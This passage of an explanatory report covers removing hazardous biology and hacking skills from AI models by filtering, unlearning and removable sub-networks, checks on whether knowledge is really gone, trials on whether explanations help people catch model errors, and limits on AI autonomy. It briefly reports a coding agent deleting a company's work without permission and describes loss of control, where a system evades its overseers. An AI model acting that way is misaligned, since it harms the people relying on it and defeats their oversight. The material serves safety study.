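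| Designing a protein with a given overall fold, on a computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The laboratory figures come from different experiments, so they can be compared only roughly. They also depend heavily on the choice of targets, since one of OpenAI's five targets accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one. The 43.7% figure came from a model that OpenAI uses internally, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. Memorised answers may also have raised some of the computer scores.

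GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from antibody fragments and redesigned the loops that attach to the target: 70% of its 182 new sequences attached. But OpenAI's models are still weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for. Attaching to a target is also an early step in making a drug, which has to be stable, safe and active in the body without attaching to the wrong things.

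General models have therefore overtaken some specialised models without making them unnecessary. Specialised models still did two of the steps in OpenAI's own experiment, which is fairly good evidence that narrow systems can be strong. It is weaker evidence that narrow tools could replace general ones, because the general model used the specialised models as parts, and Relins and Birks would treat the whole chain as general-purpose.

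The result also matters for misuse. A developer may not want every customer to be able to design proteins with its general model. If it can't make a strong model that does only one job, it may prefer a general model without a few dangerous skills.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The simplest way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is never to show it the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They designed a filter with two stages:

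1. A program counts words from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the listed words and go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges hazardous.

Filtering this way takes less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, about 8.4% of the total, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting hazardous text through. In a shorter final phase, they tried filtering with and without the classifier, and using it roughly halved the share of documents removed.

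The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that models with dangerous knowledge tend to answer correctly. On the usual multiple-choice test, a model can easily raise its score without that knowledge. Random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they added a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

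O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology. The limits in biology also withstood more than ten times as much tampering as the best methods that developers apply after training. This durability is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, because developers can't recall them or monitor their use.

Filtering weakens a model mainly by removing harmless text near the forbidden subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The other 56% could have taught the model something useful.

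A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. A company that runs its own model could use this to help trusted scientists by giving them a database that other users can't reach. For an open-weight model, it means filtering can't be the only safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues tried to add to the filter's protection by teaching models false facts about biological threats, but this had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the test.

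#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot used filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The skill came from security material mixed in with general data and from security tasks among its practice exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

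The filter had a small effect on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the tasks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A version of the new model trained without the filter solved 90.5%, and the released model solved 81%. The filter therefore reduced the gain from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by about a sixth.

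The model remained strong at ordinary programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. It was also still good at hacking in outside tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results on three "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June 2026, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

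Moonshot had a modest aim. It told reporters it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. Keeping an open model slightly behind the best closed ones may give defenders some time. But it doesn't make the model safe in the way O'Brien and colleagues tried to make theirs safe, by making it ignorant.

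Filtering probably worked better for biology because the biology tests asked for facts, which a model is unlikely to know if it hasn't read them. Hacking is more like a composite skill, and the parity networks could learn the 16-bit task once they had its parts. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find bugs and write programs has most of the parts of hacking, and Moonshot can't remove those abilities without ruining the product.

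Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, and the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. A model trained from scratch on filtered data might have scored lower, so the drop from 90.5% to 81% isn't a limit on what filtering can do. But it does show what happened when one company tried to remove one skill from a frontier-sized coding model and keep the related ones.

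### Suppressing a subject after training

Unlearning appeals to developers because it is much cheaper than retraining. They change the finished model so that it does badly on the forbidden subject and as well as before on everything else.

One method, called circuit breaking, gives the model extra training on ordinary text and hazardous text. The training keeps the activations for ordinary text as they were and pushes the activations for hazardous text to a right angle from their old direction. For example, a hazardous topic that used to produce the pattern (1, 1, 0) might now produce (1, −1, 0). These patterns are at a right angle because multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Later layers that relied on the old pattern no longer receive it.

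O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering and found that both had similarly small effects on general ability. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions about the forbidden subject and slightly worse on the harder version. It also made the model worse at using hazardous information supplied in a prompt, which filtering can't do. The two methods therefore complement each other, and models with both resisted several kinds of attack better than models with only one, although no combination withstood every attack.

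Used alone, circuit breaking didn't last, and it could stop working even when nobody was trying to defeat it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and colleagues, which suggests this happens because extra training often adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, making them look changed while leaving them mostly intact.

Newer methods suppress the knowledge at release and also try to stop the model from regaining it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes first letting a model learn a little of the forbidden subject in a trial run, to see which neurons start to respond more strongly. In the version for release, training pushes the inputs of those neurons so far below zero that the neurons barely react to small changes. Training adjusts weights according to such reactions, so further training can barely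 change the weights that feed these neurons. Doing this to too many neurons would damage the model's ordinary abilities, so the method picks only those most involved in learning the subject.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

Unlearning has to find knowledge that is spread across the network, like the skills in the parity networks. Developers could avoid this problem by deciding in advance where the knowledge will go. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for the forbidden subject and delete it when training is over. In their main experiment the subject was biology, and the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

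- Text labelled as biology passes through the whole network, but it can change only the reserved part.
- Text labelled as something else passes through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to manage without it.
- Text without a confident label trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

The method is designed for labels that are sometimes wrong. If a filter's classifier misses a biology article, the whole model learns biology from it. With this method, the reserved part has already learned some biology by the time a missed article appears, so it contributes much of the prediction, and training mostly adjusts that part.

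Shilov and colleagues measured how well this works by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden subject. In one case they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens. So the leakage was

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

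With filtering, leakage would have been 100% by the same measure, because the model would have learned normally from everything the filter missed. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though frontier models are thousands of times larger.

The biology experiment used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. The comparison models were trained on filtered data. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the model did better than the one trained with the strict filter and worse than the one trained with the milder filter. The loss of general knowledge was equivalent to training with 5–6% less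 computing power.

The removal was about as durable as strict filtering. Restoring the model's lost biology knowledge took seven times as much effort as it did after RMU, a leading unlearning method.

These models are small, and Wikipedia's biology articles don't contain instructions for making weapons. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too weak for tests of dangerous abilities, so they could only measure how badly the models predicted biology text. They also expect that their models, like models trained on filtered data, could use hazardous information given in a prompt. The method also requires a subject that people can label, and Moonshot might have trouble deciding which Python exercises count as hacking.

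Where the method works, a single training run produces two models, while filtering would require two runs. A company could keep the complete model for vetted medical researchers and release the other.

Retraining a frontier model is expensive, so other researchers want to move knowledge within an existing model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, such as Kimi K3, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The method freezes the parts that all tokens share. Training on hazardous text then updates only the router and a chosen set of experts, while training on general text updates the original experts with the chosen ones blocked. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts should gradually decay from lack of use, and the developer can then remove the chosen experts.

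### Checking that knowledge is gone

After a developer tries to remove a subject from a model, interpretability can sometimes prove that the knowledge is still there. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. One clear finding of hidden knowledge is enough to reject a claim of removal.

Confirming that no knowledge remains is much harder. If knowledge is spread as widely as Llama's knowledge of Python seems to be, there may be no particular place to look for it. Signs of the subject in the activations can also mislead, because a model reading a question about viruses may represent the word "virus" without knowing the answer.

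Before deleting anything from their bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly each language would change each part of the network if training continued without restrictions. Spanish text mostly affected the reserved part, as they had hoped. But English affected the rest of the network only slightly more than Spanish did. The leakage test found that very little Spanish was leaking into the rest of the model, although someone who saw only these measurements might have concluded that a lot was. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. The measurements helped explain why the method worked, but they couldn't have certified the result.

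The better evidence came from behaviour. If a model relearns a subject much faster than a model that never learned it, the knowledge was probably hidden rather than removed. Unlearning with RMU failed this test, while the reserved-part method did as well as strict filtering. The test depends on how little the comparison model knows about the subject, and even a strict filter lets some biology through.

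O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, which would allow a similar test of interpretability tools. Some of the models never saw most of the hazardous text, while others learned it and then had it suppressed. Researchers could give inspectors both kinds without saying which was which. If the inspectors couldn't tell them apart using a tool, nobody should use that tool to certify other models.

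Even a good interpretability tool would struggle to detect a skill like hacking, because it isn't clear what to look for. If hacking is mostly ordinary programming used against somebody else's software, an inspector searching Kimi K3.1 Pro for remaining hacking ability would mostly find the circuits that make the model good at programming.

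## Does seeing inside a system help people catch its mistakes?

A readable system that makes more mistakes than an opaque one can still be safer, if people catch enough of them. Suppose a hospital uses a strong opaque system on 10,000 cases. It gets 300 wrong, and the staff catch 20% of those errors, so 240 get through. A weaker readable system gets 400 wrong. The staff would have to catch more than 40% of those errors, over twice their rate with the opaque system, for fewer than 240 to get through.

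In general, if the opaque system makes e₁ errors and people catch a share c₁ of them, and the readable system makes e₂ errors with a catch rate of c₂, the readable system is safer when

e₂ × (1 − c₂) < e₁ × (1 − c₁),

which is the same as

c₂ > 1 − (e₁ ÷ e₂) × (1 − c₁).

If the two systems are about equally accurate, as the heart-attack models were, almost any improvement in the catch rate is enough. But if the readable system makes 600 errors, people have to catch more than 60% of them.

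The inequality treats all errors as equally serious. A hospital would probably accept several unnecessary scans to avoid one missed cancer, so it should weight each error by the harm it does. The inequality also leaves out the errors people introduce. If the staff wrongly overrule 1% of the 9,600 answers the readable system gets right, they create 96 new errors. An explanation can therefore make decisions more accurate without helping anyone catch a mistake, if it leads people to accept more of the right answers.

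### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Most experiments on this question test explanations of opaque models, but *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a model people could read in full. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. The researchers varied whether participants saw the formula or only its predictions, and whether it used two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

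In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each one, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. People who saw the two-variable formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-variable version's predictions, although people would on average have done better by copying the model.

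The researchers invented the last apartment so that the model would get its price wrong. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made the best estimates. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, had similar results.

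In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they learned that a model (or, for some of them, a human expert) would advise them. This time, seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the bad predictions. In the fourth experiment, half of 800 participants got a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the error. With the warning, people corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer had a significant effect.

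Readable models did not make people better at catching the models' mistakes in any of the four experiments. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and a specialist might be quicker to notice an unusual patient than they were to notice an unusual apartment. Still, the simplest version of the formula had only two variables, and few useful models will be easier to read than that.

### When people and the AI are equally good

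Many studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than the people and the AI together. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. An explanation that persuades people to agree with such a strong AI will raise their accuracy even if they never catch a mistake.

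Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the AI.

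On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. When people also saw highlighting, the figure was 88%, which is not a significant difference. Even explanations written by a human expert brought no significant gain over the answer and confidence alone.

The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could already answer those questions correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to ignore it.

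### Doctors and a biased model

In a trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a faulty model. According to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of nine patients whose breathing had failed and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For six patients they saw a model's predictions, and about half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

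Some of the models had a deliberate bias. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time, and the predictions changed that figure by the following number of percentage points:

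| What the clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians got about 38.3% of their judgements wrong without the heat maps and 35–37% wrong with them, so the maps removed only about 6% of the errors. In the invented hospital, reading the system would have to help people catch 25% of the errors they would otherwise miss, to cut the share missed from 80% to 60%. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious and expected the clinicians to notice them.

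Overreliance, or accepting a system's output when it is wrong, can be severe when people get no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A catch rate of 20% is therefore not unrealistically low for the invented hospital, although real products should be wrong less often than this simulated one. Experience seems to have made much more difference than Jabbour's heat maps did.

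### Newer trials in medicine

Language models can give their reasons in words, which doctors may find easier to check than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. A control group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 (now a very old model) as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

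Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. Those who saw the diagnosis with only a short text accepted 25.0% of the wrong ones when the text was correct and 30.6% when it wasn't. Seeing the reasoning therefore didn't help radiologists catch more errors, since both groups caught about 70%. These rates are rough because GPT-4 misdiagnosed only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and five when it didn't.

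Some of the improvement came from better advice, since reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75% to 80%. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also at least as likely to accept a correct diagnosis as those who saw only the diagnosis, and clearly more likely when the text contained mistakes (94.0% against 81.2%). They still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the advice. So the reasoning itself probably helped, but by persuading radiologists to accept correct answers. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

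The list of five diagnoses led to the most overreliance. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists accepted it 63.3% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80.0% if it wasn't. Spitzer and colleagues think a list seems to cover every possibility, so doctors stop looking for others.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested a design closer to what Rudin recommends. The model estimated the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images, much like the bird network described earlier. Ten clinicians estimated ages from 65 images, first unaided, then with the model's estimates, and then with its explanations as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, and to 14.3 when the explanations were added. The second improvement was too small to distinguish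 from chance, though a study of ten people could easily miss a real effect. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days.

Clinicians reacted very differently to the explanations, and some did worse with them. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit. But clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, so they seem to have had some idea of whether the explanations were working for them.

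*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a larger trial with a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from the heat map wasn't statistically significant.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

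Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, mostly agree with these trials. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles. Its comparisons of AI with and without explanations involved 7,706 people. People who saw the AI's answer with an explanation did better than people with no AI, but only slightly better than people who saw the answer alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, so the true benefit may be smaller. Haag found no significant difference between kinds of explanation.

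There are exceptions, such as a study cited in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* looked at four commonly studied influences on clinicians: explanations, the clinicians' expertise, what they thought of AI beforehand, and whether the AI was right. It found the most consistent effects for the last two.

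A more hopeful possibility is that explanations work, but only if people can learn from them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions and never found out which were correct. The re-analysis compared each team of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. Teams given explanations but no feedback did worse by 0.31 standard deviations, while teams given both did better by 0.30.

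The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and comes from only 24 of the 370 results in the dataset. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each question whether they had been right. Their teams of people and AI did better than either alone, as Berger and colleagues would expect, but they did equally well without explanations.

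Feedback may also fail when people have already accepted an AI's output. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians received an AI's incorrect prediction that some patients would be especially sensitive to a treatment. They could see from the patients' recoveries that the treatment worked equally well for these patients and the others or, in a second experiment, that it didn't work for anyone. Most physicians still gave it more often to the "sensitive" patients and rated it more effective for them.

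### Why explanations don't help more

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy with coefficients have less attention left for the apartment itself. This would explain why the warning about unusual apartments worked, and why people who saw the eight-variable formula, the most detailed display, did worst on several measures. Understanding the model may also have anchored people. In the first two experiments they had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, so those who guessed it accurately already had too high a price in mind.

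People can also take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but didn't make them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a prediction could tell fairly well when to trust the AI, relying on it more when it was right. Explanations made people rely on the AI more without making them more accurate, and fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive. This is a particular problem for general-purpose models because they give fluent reasons, which Relins and Birks considered a danger in police work.

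A bad explanation can do harm even when the answer is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) describes an experiment in which 160 people got AI advice, sometimes with incorrect explanations for correct answers. People picked up faulty reasoning from these explanations, which damaged their understanding of how to do the task once the AI was gone. A hospital that counted only wrong diagnoses would miss this effect.

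Lack of time makes all of this worse. The clinicians in Nicolson's study spent an average of 17.2 seconds on each image with the model's estimate and 19.6 seconds when they also had an explanation, which left them little time to question the model. In the invented hospital, spending one extra minute on each case would take 167 hours. If the staff caught 160 errors that way, each one would take more than an hour to find, with nearly all of that time spent on cases the system had got right.

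Finally, the explanation may not expose the fault. The apartment formula went wrong because it left out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and a display of what a model uses doesn't show what is missing. Similarly, if an AI labels a review positive and highlights its cheerful opening, a reader may never reach the complaint at the end. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer isn't enough to find the right one.

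The heat maps in Jabbour's study did show the fault, so missing information can't explain the result. A clinician still had to know what the map meant, notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, and set aside a prediction that might have been correct for some other reason.

Some of the more promising remedies don't require a readable model. A separate program can warn people about unusual cases, and most models can output a confidence estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own judgement first, though Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which doctors benefited more from suggestions given before they formed a hypothesis. The best order may depend on whether a hospital is more worried about doctors missing something or copying the AI's mistakes.

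### Users and auditors

The people in these experiments were users, who see one case at a time, usually in a hurry, and can only accept or reject the answer. A developer or auditor can study a model for weeks before release, compare thousands of cases, and change the model or refuse to release it.

Acting as auditors, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they knew it would overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They write that such a case would have been harder to find with a black box. But seeing the same formula made their participants worse at correcting the error. In the pneumonia project, too, researchers found the dangerous rule about asthma before any doctor had to notice it while treating a patient.

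Comparing many cases can also help people notice a problem they would miss in a single case. A clinician who sees one heat map with a bright patch over a bone may assume the map is slightly inaccurate. An auditor who finds the same patch in most of the maps from 200 patients over 80 has good reason to suspect that the model is responding to age.

An audit changes the break-even calculation. If auditors remove a share a of the readable system's errors before release, the number that get through is

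e₂ × (1 − a) × (1 − c₂).

Suppose reading the system doesn't help the hospital's staff, so they still catch 20%. The readable system then lets through 400 × (1 − a) × 0.8 errors, which is less than 240 if a is more than 25%. The auditors would have to prevent more than 100 of the 400 errors. Correcting one bad rule that affects a common kind of patient might be enough.

Auditors can also improve opaque systems by testing them on different groups of patients, then retraining them or adjusting their thresholds. Readability is an advantage only to the extent that it helps auditors find faults these tests miss, or repair faults with less damage. This seems likely for models of tabular data, because an auditor may notice a strange curve and so find a fault that affects a kind of patient nobody thought to include in the tests.

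The evidence is more mixed for language models. Some of the tools described earlier helped auditors or AI agents investigate faulty models, while others gave no clear advantage. These results are more encouraging than most of those for users, but they don't show how much a human auditor would gain. The most informative test would resemble the experiments on users, comparing auditors with and without a tool on the same faulty models and counting the faults they find and the false alarms they raise.

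#### Letting experts correct the model

Doctors know things about illness that most model auditors don't, so a strict division of labour would waste their knowledge. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system that would let them contribute it without learning how neural networks work. It is a research plan rather than a working system. It would go through these steps:

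1. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis asks the system why the model made it.
2. The system examines the model's internals and describes in medical terms what led to the diagnosis.
3. The doctor points out a mistake, for instance that the model has assumed something about the patient's age group that doesn't apply to this patient.
4. An AI agent looks for the features or circuits behind the mistake, compares several ways of changing them, and predicts the side effects.
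5. The agent permanently changes the model, checks the result on other cases and reports back to the doctor.

Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts catch more errors. An explanation that makes someone trust a wrong answer would count as a failure. This is the right measure because explanations have often raised people's confidence without raising their accuracy. The proposal also gives users some of an auditor's power, since a doctor who found a mistake could correct it for every later patient.

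The same power would make a doctor's mistakes permanent. In one of Barez's examples, a patient with a cough and shortness of breath has just taken a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the system explains that the model gave too little weight to the flight. Barez treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis and would steer the model toward it. But long flights also raise the risk of a blood clot in the lung, which can cause both symptoms and can kill. The explanation would be accurate, but the correction could teach the model to reassure people who need urgent treatment. Someone who understands both medicine and the model would have to test each correction on other patients' records before it took effect.

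## How much harm do the limits prevent?

Some mistakes will get past both a system's users and its auditors. The damage then depends on what the system can affect and how quickly anyone can stop it. In August 2012, a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The program's very narrow scope did not prevent this, but a cap on its total orders would have limited the loss.

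A limit has to match the harm it is meant to prevent. With ordinary error, the system does its job badly. With misuse, it may work perfectly for someone who wants to hurt people. With loss of control, it pursues something its developers and users didn't ask for, and they can't stop it. Roughly, the limits affect these harms as follows:

| Harm | Less capability | Less generality | Less autonomy |
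|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Usually more mistakes | Easier to test, but still unreliable on unusual cases | People or fixed rules can stop a mistake before it does damage |
| Misuse | Less help for an attacker | Helps only if it removes the dangerous skill | Attacks take more human work, but the system can still give dangerous answers |
| Loss of control | Weaker plans for evading people | Fewer ways to carry out a plan | Fewer chances to act without people |

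In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, universities and governments in 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their joint statement divides limits in the same way and gives a technique for each. Developers can limit autonomy by sandboxing an agent, or running it in a closed environment where it can't affect much. They can limit generality by unlearning, and capability by using a system no stronger than the job requires. Many people ask chatbots only for facts, summaries or ideas, which rarely requires the best model available.

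The Singapore group sees the large choice of techniques as an advantage, but the techniques are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". Unlearning also prevents some legitimate uses, and people can often reverse it. The group took its three-part scheme from Aguirre's work on Tool AI, so its agreement with him isn't independent evidence for the scheme.

Limits on autonomy are probably the most useful limits against ordinary error, but how well they work varies a lot. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted much of a software company's work without permission. Requiring a person to approve each command prevents only the mistakes that person catches. If the agent works on a copy, or is blocked from deleting anything, the company is protected even when nobody notices the mistake.

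### A narrow model that missed most cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, so hospitals want to detect it early. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, sold them a model that estimates each patient's risk. More than half of American hospitals used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model did only this task, did not treat patients, and was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

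It still did badly. Another article, the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, describes a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers got 0.63 when they ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising an alert for nearly one patient in five, and staff learn to ignore alerts when there are so many.

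Part of the problem was that Epic defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Patients whose sepsis doctors never recognised were labelled in the training data as not having it.

The model also used as an input whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its risk score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and prescribes antibiotics at 2:00, the score jumps at 2:05, and the doctor orders further tests at 2:30. If the developers date the sepsis from 2:30, the model appears to have predicted it 25 minutes early.

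An inspector could easily have found the second fault from a list of the inputs, and the weight on antibiotics would have shown how much the score relied on them. But Epic kept the formula secret, so hospitals couldn't read the model even though it was simple. The first fault isn't visible in the weights. To find it, an inspector would have had to read how Epic defined sepsis in the training data, or test the model only on predictions made before treatment, as the Michigan researchers did. Epic overhauled the model in 2022.

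The model was also less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. These include some of the hospitals with the most to gain from a good warning system.

### Keeping a model where it works

A model can have one narrow task and still meet a very wide range of patients. One remedy is bounded specialisation, in which developers limit the cases a model handles as well as its task:

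1. They define the domain where they trust the model, such as adults on general wards who don't have cancer.
2. A separate check looks for cases outside that domain.
3. The system passes those cases to a person or to another model built for them.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are unlike anyone in the training data. The model is wrong about 2% of the ordinary patients and 20% of the unusual ones, so it makes 190 + 100 = 290 errors. Now the hospital adds a detector that sends 80% of the unusual patients to doctors, along with 5% of the ordinary ones by mistake. The doctors see 875 patients and are wrong about 5% of them, which is about 44 errors. The model makes about 180 errors on the remaining ordinary patients and 20 on the remaining unusual ones. Together, the doctors and the model make about 244 errors, down from 290 without the detector.

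That is 46 fewer errors, a useful but modest improvement, and more than half of the patients the doctors see are ordinary ones. If the doctors were also wrong about 20% of the unusual patients, passing those patients on would prevent no errors. Passing them on helps only if someone is better than the model at the hard cases, and doctors may lose that skill if the model handles all the easy ones.

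Detecting inputs unlike the training data is also difficult. The simplest check is whether each value falls within its range in that data. This check might well have missed the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because neither number is strange by itself. A better check compares whole cases, for example by measuring how far a new patient is from the most similar patients in the training data. But no check for unusual inputs would have found Epic's main fault, because the model's definition of sepsis was wrong for ordinary patients as well.

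### When the narrow skill is the dangerous one

Narrowness prevents misuse only if the system lacks the dangerous skill. In 2022, researchers showed that a model for designing drugs could also be put to dangerous use. Such a model would look safe if judged by its generality or autonomy, since it is narrow and only makes suggestions.

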